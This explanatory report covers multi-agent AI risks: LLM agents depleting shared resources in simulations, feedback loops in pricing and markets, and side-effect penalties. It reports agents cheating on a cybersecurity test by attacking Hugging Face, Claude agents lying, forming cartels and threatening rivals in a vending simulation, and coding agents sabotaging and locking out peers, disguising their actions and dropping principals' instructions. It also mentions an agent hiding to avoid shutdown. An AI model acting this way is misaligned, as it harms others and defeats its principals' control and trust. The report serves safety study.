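| Qwen-110B | 20% | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 20 |

Each agent would have collected 120 units by taking 10 every month. The Llama agents averaged 20, which means the five of them took the whole stock in the first month.

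Conversation helped the more successful models, and overuse rose by 22% without it. However, the agreements were not very robust. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These models are old, but newer ones have also struggled to manage a lake that follows the same rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of five agents needed 7 units a round and starved if its harvest and savings fell short. In half of the main runs, the agents could also write laws as short Python programs and adopt them by majority vote, much as Ostrom's principle of shared rule-making suggests. A run succeeded if the group lasted 12 rounds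 and nobody starved.

| Lake | Sustainable harvest (the group needs 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinking further | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement on the abundant lake is promising, but it is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. On the poorest lake, 28 units could feed only four of the five agents. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the victim. In a controlled replay of one such law, the agents cast 8% of their votes in favor when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal came later and the preview showed no effects. When the group started with a shared treasury of 100 units, the success rate rose to 27.5%, usually with all five members still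 present.

### A reserve that runs down slowly

Many of the agents in GovSim emptied the lake almost immediately. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) examined a slower decline. Four copies of a model each managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds. After using its own daytime surplus, each household still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, or 11 kWh for all four. Its agent could draw this from a shared reserve, switch off some devices, or fall back on the grid. Each agent had instructions to keep its own power supply going. The agents knew that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but they could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

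The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. Each day it gained

r × S × (1 − S/60)

Here S is the amount of energy in the reserve and r sets how fast it recovers. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. The researchers varied r so that the group's need was below, equal to or above this maximum. They measured how far the reserve fell below half of its current capacity, averaged over all rounds.

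| Need divided by largest daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 1.2 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

In the last row, the largest daily gain was 9.17 kWh, so the shortage was initially only 1.83 kWh a night. Saving a little under half a kWh per household, less than 5% of each household's total night-time use, would have roughly closed the gap. The reserve still ended up nearly empty in 29 of the 30 runs.

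Under the formula, a small shortage can do so much damage because a lower stock recovers more slowly. If the households drew 11 kWh every night and the reserve's capacity stayed constant, the reserve would lose 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and it would be empty in the tenth. In the actual runs, over 90% of the emergency grid power came in the second half, long after the decisions that had made it necessary.

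### Larger groups and selfish instructions

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The common-pool game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every player takes either half or all of an equal share of the stock, and sees only how many others took half in the previous round.

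Groups of up to 256 strategies then played each other. With group-minded instructions, the Claude and GPT strategies did well at every group size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, so a developer who tested only that size would have missed that they achieved only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64, even when no player had selfish instructions.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of users with better results. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four in the common-pool game achieved 91% of the possible welfare, while groups of 64 achieved 15%. The share of users with selfish instructions was 44% with groups of four and 81% with groups of 64.

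The game's growth rule suggests why group size matters. When the stock is full and every other agent holds back, an agent that takes its whole share doubles its harvest for that round. This reduces the next round's stock to 84% of its maximum in a group of four, but leaves it above 99% in a group of 64, where the agent is hardly affected by the depletion it causes. Small groups also make it more likely that considerate agents end up together, do well and attract imitators.

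These results depend on users choosing instructions purely by their payoff. Willis and colleagues leave out switching costs and brand loyalty, and present the findings as signs of risk rather than predictions.

### Motive, foresight and coordination

The collapse of a shared stock does not show whether the agents failed to think ahead or responded sensibly to each other. In the first month, the Llama agents gave up 120 units each for 20, which looks like a failure to think ahead. But taking everything can be an agent's best response when the others do the same. If four agents take 20 units each, the fifth gains little by leaving part of the last 20 in the lake, because those units would double but the others would probably take most of them.

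Piatti and colleagues have better evidence of poor foresight. They asked each model how much it would harvest without any group discussion, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test correlated closely with survival times (R² = 0.92), although more capable models might simply do better at both. Telling agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount extended survival by four months on average. The researchers describe this prompt as moral reasoning ("what if everybody does that?"), but it also gives agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly by sparing them the calculation.

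Selfish motives clearly matter in the newcomer experiment and in the strategies that Willis and colleagues tested, but they do not fully explain the drained energy reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely selfish optimisers would do. Optimisers that valued each round at 95% of the one before preserved the reserve, while those that valued it at 90% depleted the reserve about as badly as the language models did. The calculation assumes that a kWh of grid power is twice as bad as a kWh of switched-off devices. The language models were never given these weights, and if they treated the two as equally bad, they had less reason to save.

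More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall in the reserve from 45.5% to 10.2%, but did not help GPT or Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that they cannot distinguish between poor planning, misunderstanding of how the reserve recovers, and failure to coordinate as causes. Giving one agent control of all four households would have helped, because if that agent also drained the reserve, coordination could not be the main problem. In a similar comparison by Perolat and colleagues, a single reinforcement learner preserved the stock that a group destroyed.

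Talking and voting did not solve the problem on Rehm's poorest lake, even though some agents proposed laws that could have saved the group. Someone had to lose, and the agents could not agree on who. Larger initial savings helped because then no one had to lose.

### From simulated lakes to deployed agents

Ruin is probably less common among deployed agents than in these simulations. API credits are restored at each reset, no matter how few are left, and an owner can step in before a resource collapses. The closest digital parallel may be a free service that its owner closes or restricts after too much automated use, because access may not return when traffic falls. Shared batteries and water supplies are closer to the models, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that their modeled reserve leaves out the network limits and battery chemistry of a real one.

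The agents are also unrepresentative. Most of the 2026 results come from smaller models, often with little reasoning, and each group usually contained copies of a single model. In one of Rehm's tests, changing a single sentence in the prompt raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so a survival rate from one prompt is weak evidence of how the same model would behave under another.

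The simulations are too optimistic in some ways. Agents at the lake knew the size of the stock, the number of users and how quickly the fish would recover. An agent booking a trip may know none of this. It may not learn that it shares a pool of credits until the credits run out and a call fails.

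## Feedback loops between agents that react to each other

An agent's response to a failed call can do more damage than the failure. Suppose several agents together send 90 calls a minute to an API that answers up to 100 and rejects the rest. A burst of extra work raises the total to 140 for one minute, and the API rejects 40. If the agents resend each rejected call a minute later, the API receives 130 calls, then 120, 110 and 100, and the backlog is gone. If they send two new calls for every rejection, the API receives 170 calls, then 230 and 350, and traffic keeps growing even though the extra work came only once.

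This is a feedback loop, in which one agent's action affects another, whose response then affects the first. Whether the loop escalates can depend on the size of the first disturbance. If the API had rejected only five calls, the agents would have replaced them with ten, and the API would have answered all 100. With two new calls per rejection, traffic grows only if the API rejects more than ten calls at the start.

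### Two booksellers and a textbook about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove each other's prices for a book into the millions of dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. His lab wanted a spare copy of the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly*, and Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

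Eisen watched the two new copies for more than a week and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If profnath had started at $100, bordeebook would have asked about $127, profnath would have followed at just under $127, and bordeebook would have gone up to about $161. Each full round multiplied both prices by

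0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At one round a day, a price would take about seven weeks to rise from $135 to $23.7 million. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, eight rounds after Eisen had seen it at $3.5 million. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook's program multiplied that price by its usual factor and lowered its own to $134.97.

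Each seller's pricing rule makes sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. The harm was probably small, since anyone who only wanted to read the book could buy a used copy. But neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check", and Eisen doubted this was the only such spiral.

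### Loop gain

Loop gain is the factor by which a change grows each time it goes once around the loop. If agent A answers a change of one unit in B's behavior with a change of a units, and B answers a change of one unit in A's with b units, the gain is

g = a × b

If each round of reactions multiplies a change by a gain g, an initial change of x becomes gx after one round and g²x after two. The change grows if g is above 1 and dies out if g is between 0 and 1. The booksellers' gain was 1.268, although profnath's own factor was below 1. A tester who ran only profnath's program against a fixed rival price would have seen it cut the price by a fraction of a percent and stop.

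A loop can do considerable damage even if its gain is below 1, because in many cases the successive changes add up. If one sale lowers a price by x, and the sales it provokes lower the price by gx, then g²x and so on, the total fall is

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

With a gain of 0.5, the total fall is twice as large as the first, and with a gain of 0.9, it is ten times as large.

When many agents react to the same signal, their responses add up. Suppose a 1% fall in a price makes each investment fund sell enough to lower it by another 0.02%. With one fund, the gain (the size of each further fall relative to the one before it) is 0.02, and the effect is hardly measurable. With 40 funds, the gain is 0.8, and the price falls five times as far as it would have without them. With 60, the gain is 1.2, and each round of selling is larger than the last. Every fund follows the same cautious rule,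 and only the number of funds has changed. This makes similar agents riskier together, in addition to the crowding that occurs when they choose alike.

No loop grows forever, because agents may run out of money or things to sell, or a person may step in. Designers can also lower the gain in advance, for example by making agents wait longer after each failed call, or cap the response. A maximum price of $200 in either bookseller's program would have stopped the spiral. Responses in the opposite direction also help, as when some traders buy because the price has fallen, but they have to be moderate. Otherwise the agents will overshoot, like the commuters who all switched roads every morning.

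### Forced sales in August 2007

A far more expensive loop seems to have hit investment funds in the week of August 6, 2007. The funds bought stocks that their statistical models rated highly and sold short those rated poorly, meaning that they borrowed shares, sold them and planned to buy them back at a lower price. Because the two sides were about equal in size, gains on one were supposed to offset losses on the other when the whole market rose or fell.

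*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes the following explanation for the losses at quantitative stock funds that month. A large fund or a bank's trading desk suddenly had to raise cash, possibly because of losses on mortgage-related investments, and quickly closed its stock positions. Its sales pushed down the stocks it had owned, and its purchases pushed up the stocks it had sold short. Funds with similar models held similar positions, so they lost money on both sides. Many then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

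Borrowed money makes these loops stronger. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and holds $800 million in stocks. If the stocks fall by 1%, the fund loses $8 million and has $92 million left. To get back to eight dollars of stock for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $56 million of stock, or about 7% of its holdings. If all similar funds do this and their combined sales lower prices by more than the original 1%, the loop gain is above 1. Khandani and Lo think that funds had been borrowing more in the years before 2007 because competition had reduced the profit on each trade.

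In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) tried to date the events more precisely. They simulated typical portfolios and analyzed about 805 million stock trades from July to September 2007. The table combines the accounts from both papers.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| July | Some funds probably begin to sell steadily |
| August 1 | A burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. |
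| August 6 | Heavier selling from the opening until 1 p.m. |
| August 7–8 | Large losses at the funds, although the overall market barely moves |
| August 9 | Losses continue as the S&P 500 index falls by almost 3% |
| August 10 | The funds' strategies recover much of the loss, but not all of it |

The press reported that the funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7%. Funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

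In the second paper, Khandani and Lo also infer that market makers began to withdraw on August 8, which would have strengthened the loop as it ran. Market makers are traders who buy from anyone who wants to sell and sell to anyone who wants to buy, for a small margin. Khandani and Lo infer the withdrawal because a simple market-making strategy would have lost money that week but made money before and after it. With fewer market makers, each forced sale would have moved prices further and caused larger losses at the other funds.

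All of this is an inference, because the funds keep their positions secret. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and say that, as outsiders, they may be very wrong. In the first paper, they assumed that people in the industry already knew what had happened. In the second, they withdrew this and suggested that even those directly involved may not have been fully aware of the wider situation. That seems plausible for agents inside a feedback loop, since each fund could see its own losses and sales but not how many others held the same stocks. Khandani and Lo quote a contemporary analysis by Rothman, who concluded that the funds' risk models had not allowed for the funds "creating our own contagion".

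The first seller harmed the others as a side effect. Because the harm came through prices, it was a pecuniary externality. Whoever bought the stocks cheaply gained part of what the funds lost.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The loop of 2007 took days. On May 6, 2010, another one ran its course in minutes. It centered on the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index and was then worth about $50,000. All trading in it takes place electronically on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. The main official account is a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017). In New York time, the sequence was as follows:

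1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day of unusually nervous trading, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
2. Fast automated traders and others bought the first contracts. Some passed the pressure on to the stock market by buying E-minis and selling the underlying shares.
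3. By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and prices were falling quickly. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.
5. Many individual stocks and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.
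6. By 3:08 p.m., the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the drop.

The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

The selling program's rule made a loop possible because it treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. Volume can also rise when fast traders sell the same contracts to each other. Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reports that Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume". The program sold contracts, the fast traders traded them with each other, volume rose, and the program sold faster.

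A rough calculation suggests that this loop was not enough to cause runaway selling. If each contract the program sold changed hands m times, it added m contracts to the volume, and the program responded by selling 0.09m more. Selling would run away only if 0.09m were above 1, which requires every contract to change hands more than 11 times. If each did so five times, 0.09m would be 0.45, and the program's selling rate would level off at about 1.8 times what it would be without the loop, which is still a lot of extra pressure in a thin market.

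Falling prices created a second loop. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops below a set level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Shortly before the pause, the fastest traders also quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further as they sold.

### Who caused the crash

The fast traders' role is disputed. An earlier version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The 2017 version, which uses records from more than 15,000 trading accounts, instead emphasizes how little the fast traders' behavior changed. It focuses on the 16 most active accounts among those that constantly bought and sold without building up large positions. The relationship between these accounts' trades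 and prices was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

The two versions are compatible. A trader that always sells its contracts within moments of buying them does little damage when other buyers are waiting, but it can speed up a fall in prices when there are none. The traders didn't have to change their behavior to cause the problem, and a test on an ordinary day would not have revealed it.

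CME Group (2010) objected to the attention paid to the selling program, pointing out that its orders made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the crash. The company had an interest in defending its market. Total volume is also a poor measure of how many buyers were willing to keep their contracts if fast traders were handing the same ones back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

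CME Group's more important observation is that the program sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. Its selling rate more than doubled after the pause, from 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes to the remaining 40,000 in about six or seven. This faster selling did not cause a second crash, so the program was probably dangerous only in combination with the shortage of buyers at 2:45 p.m.

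Others have looked for causes outside the program. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Easley, Lopez and O'Hara, who found abnormal trading patterns hours earlier. The data company Nanex argued that none of the seller's orders were for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were.

CME Group credits the five-second pause with ending the fall. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. This gave potential buyers time to respond before the fast traders and the selling program could trade again. The timing fits this explanation well, but a single case cannot show what would have happened without the pause.

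US regulators extended the idea to other markets. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved trial pauses for individual stocks, and in 2013 it began replacing them with price bands outside which stocks cannot trade. It also banned stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at absurd prices such as one cent. These had produced some of the strangest trades that afternoon. An advisory committee published further recommendations in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Trading in US stocks and E-minis now stops if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*. Overnight, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour pauses E-mini trading for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

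### Agents that interpret each other

The programs in these episodes mostly followed fixed rules or statistical models. They did not reason about each other. A bookseller's agent built on a current language model might well notice that $23 million is too much for a textbook, which would break the loop. But language models also respond to what they infer about other agents' actions and motives, which makes new kinds of loops possible.

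One feedback loop works through imitation. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that a group of the company's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and that one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Each agent that joined could therefore give others a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong this effect is. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests.

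Suspicion may also create a feedback loop, because an agent that expects exploitation may treat harmless rivals badly and give them a reason to retaliate. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing vending-machine businesses, some Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this partly to training that was meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. This result alone doesn't show that a cycle of retaliation took place.

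### Three coding agents and one backend

Anthropic observed retaliation more directly in the experiment in which coding agents disabled each other's accounts. Three copies of the same Claude model, each running on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) on a fourth machine. One agent had to rewrite it in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

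When the Rust agent installs its version on the shared server, it displaces whatever the TypeScript agent has put there. This first damage is an unintended side effect of the Rust agent doing its job, but the TypeScript agent sees its work disappear without explanation. All of the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose.

The agents then began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised what they were doing. Their suspicion of each other, which had been mistaken, was now correct, and anything an agent did in response gave the others better evidence of hostility. By then the agents intended the harm, so it was no longer a side effect.

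Mistaking an accident for an attack strengthens the feedback loop, because an attack seems to justify a stronger response. Some agents recognized how far the conflict could escalate. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

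Anthropic sorted episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. Anthropic counted all other episodes as unsettled.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
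| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, mostly within two hours |

The loop usually ended when an agent realized that the others had conflicting instructions and told them so. Agents left apologies in the project's files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

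The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its episodes, an agent first ended the conflict by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. If a person is supposed to intervene, a lockout in the first few minutes may happen before anyone has looked.

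The experiment also gives little evidence of how often such fights occur. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, notes that the researchers created the conflict themselves and gave the agents full administrative rights, and it describes the experiment as closer to a stress test. Anthropic says that behavior in real-world use inspired the setup. All three agents were also copies of one model, so they were likely to misread each other in the same way. Anderson expects the problem to grow if training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, because smaller mistakes could then start a conflict.

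In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents ended the fight by agreeing to write the backend in all three languages, compare the versions' performance and keep the fastest. In one of these episodes, the Rust agent had privately reasoned that Rust would probably win such a contest, and that it should not appear to be choosing the measurements to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their assignments. The agreement produced a working server, and at least two principals had to be disappointed because the backend could use only one of the three languages. But the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to drop, and no principal had agreed to the contest.

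## Whether single-agent side-effect methods work with many agents

The conflict between the three coding agents began with an ordinary side effect, when one agent installed its backend over another's. A penalty for side effects might have prevented it. AI safety researchers proposed several such penalties between 2018 and 2020, but designed them for a single agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted this limitation in their survey and listed side effects among several agents as an open question.

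### Three ways to value future options

Three methods from that period add a term to the agent's task reward that favors keeping many future options open. People may want to use a vase later, so such an agent will tend to leave it intact, even if its designer never thought of vases. The agent can still do damage that its task requires. For example, it can break eggs to make an omelette, because it gains more from the omelette than it loses by breaking them.

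Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty proportional to

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from situation x to state s. If the fastest route takes N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is 1 or slightly less. If no route exists, R is 0. The baseline is a situation used for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Because of the "max", the penalty counts only reductions in reachability. The original tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, an agent with this penalty pushed a box to a spot where it could still be moved, while an agent with a simpler penalty for irreversible changes pushed the box into a corner.

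Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. Their agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · (sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / scale

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and λ is the penalty's weight. Each i stands for an auxiliary reward function, which the designer can generate at random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is what it could collect after doing nothing for one step. The scale keeps the penalty comparable across situations. In the 2019 experiments, this agent achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds, while relative reachability did so in three and an agent without a penalty in two.

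The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. Such an agent can keep more options by hiding, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

The future-task method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, uses a bonus instead of a penalty:

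bonus = β · D · (sum over i of F(i) · Vᵢ(s))

F(i) is the probability that the agent's next task will be to reach goal i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that goal from state s. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the 2020 gridworlds, the final version of this method avoided every side effect wherever the researchers could calculate the bonus exactly. In the largest world they had to approximate it, and side effects fell from three per episode to about one.

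These results are several years old, and most come from worlds with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. In one of four tasks, the agent with this penalty caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the agent's own Q-values with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models.

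In all three original methods, R, Q and V describe what the acting agent itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticize the methods for this, and the SafeLife paper says that it neither assumes nor models the presence of another agent.

### An agent that keeps a shared tool

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared toolshed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. Suppose the tool is the only hammer, agent A has finished its work five steps from the shed, and agent B is waiting for the hammer.

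Let A's ability to do another hammering job be 0.9ᴺ, where N is the number of steps before it could start. With the hammer in its hand, A could start immediately, so the value is 1. If the hammer were in the shed, A could start only after five steps, so the value would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| Method | Comparison for a hammering job | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.59 − 1 is negative, so it counts as 0 | No penalty |
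| Attainable utility preservation | 1 and 0.59 differ by 0.41 | Penalty of 0.41 before scaling |
| Future tasks, basic version | 1 is more than 0.59 | Larger bonus for keeping the hammer |

Relative reachability does not discourage A from keeping the hammer for such jobs, because A can still build whatever it could build before and can still put the hammer back. If γ is below 1, A does receive a small penalty, because states with the hammer in the shed are now five steps away. But the penalty depends only on the length of A's walk, not on how many agents are waiting.

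Attainable utility preservation can penalize A because A has gained something. The calculation in the table compares A's situation with one in which the hammer is in the shed, but the published method compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which gives a stranger result. Suppose that B will take the hammer as soon as it is free and use it for 20 steps.

1. A takes the hammer just before B can. If A had paused, it would have had to wait 20 steps, and its value would have been 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Taking the hammer therefore costs A a penalty of about 0.88. If nobody else wanted the hammer, the penalty would be only 0.1, for a delay of one step.
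2. A finishes its work and keeps the hammer. Doing nothing also means keeping it, so the penalty is zero.
3. A puts the hammer back in the shed and B takes it. A's value drops from 1 to about 0.12, so the penalty is again about 0.88.

The method discourages A from taking a tool that someone else wants, which is often desirable. But once A has the tool, A gets no penalty for keeping it and a large penalty for returning it, especially if another agent is waiting.

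None of these numbers measures what B lost. The 0.88 comes from the time A would have to wait, and it would be the same whether B needed the hammer for an emergency repair or just wanted to crack nuts. A loss to B affects A's score only if it also changes what A could bring about.

### Interference incentives

The basic future-task bonus ignores other agents, and it can also give A a reason to stop them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and the fastest route left the sushi alone. But once the person has eaten the sushi, no future task that involves it is possible, so with the basic bonus the agent took a longer route and removed the dish from the belt.

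The 2020 paper defines this problem formally, relative to a baseline policy, which is a default course of action such as doing nothing. Interference is any departure from that policy for a purpose other than the current task. The bonus creates an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the bonus.

Such incentives are easy to create. Suppose that an irreversible change will happen by default, but the agent can hold it off for as long as it likes. Some future tasks require the old state and others the new one. Stopping the change keeps both kinds possible, at the cost of one extra step for tasks that need the new state. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent then has an interference incentive if

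F(old) > (1 − γ) · F(new)

When γ is 0.99, the agent has a reason to stop the change unless tasks that need the new state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the old one. Other agents constantly cause changes like this. When B buys the last seats on a flight, A can no longer sell them to a future client, so A has a reason to reserve them first.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues filter the future tasks. An imaginary reference agent follows the baseline policy from the start, and A gets credit for a future task only once both of them could have completed it. The value of task i becomes the expected value of

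γ raised to the power max(N, N′)

where N is the number of steps A would need and N′ the number the reference agent would need. In the restaurant, the reference agent does nothing and the person eats the sushi, so N′ is infinite. Tasks that need the sushi are worth nothing to A whatever it does, and A leaves the dish alone. With the filter, A also has no reason to keep the hammer for future jobs. It would get 0.59 for a hammering job either way. But that also means those jobs give it no reason to return the hammer.

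The filter works because no policy can earn a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. The larger of N and N′ is at least N′, and γ is below 1, so A gets at most γ to the power N′ for any task. If A follows the baseline policy, it is always in the same state as the reference agent, so N equals N′ and A gets exactly that maximum. This is true for every task at every moment, so the baseline policy also earns the maximum total.

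This proof covers only deterministic worlds. In a random world, A can follow the baseline policy and still end up in a different state from the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose the future task is to put flowers in the vase, ignoring the number of steps. If A does nothing, the vase has an independent 0.9 probability of surviving in each of the two worlds, A's and the reference agent's, so it survives in both with a probability of 0.81. If A guards the vase, that probability rises to 0.9. Guarding the vase now earns more than doing nothing, so A again has an incentive to interfere.

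The comparison would be fair if the person made the same random choice in both worlds. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere. This gap in the proof is important when there are other agents. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may book a seat in one run and not in the next, and A cannot rerun another company's agent to find out what it would have done.

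The filter also has a drawback when it works. If B is about to delete a database that both agents use, the baseline includes the deletion, so the bonus gives A no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to avoid causing harm, not to prevent harm that would happen by default.

### When others respond to inaction

All three methods need a baseline, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the results of relative reachability are sensitive to which one the designer picks. Researchers have mainly considered three baselines.

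| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it began | It takes the sushi off the belt |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its last action | It leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

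After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so letting it break ends the penalty. The stepwise baseline avoids this but has trouble with delayed effects. In the last example, the agent has to open the door to go to the store. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

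The researchers disagree about which problem is worse. Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline, partly because they want the baseline to account for how other agents, such as people, respond. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of it when they revised their 2018 paper, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline policy from the start. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be a poor default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and spilling coffee in the car does not count as a side effect compared with the crash.

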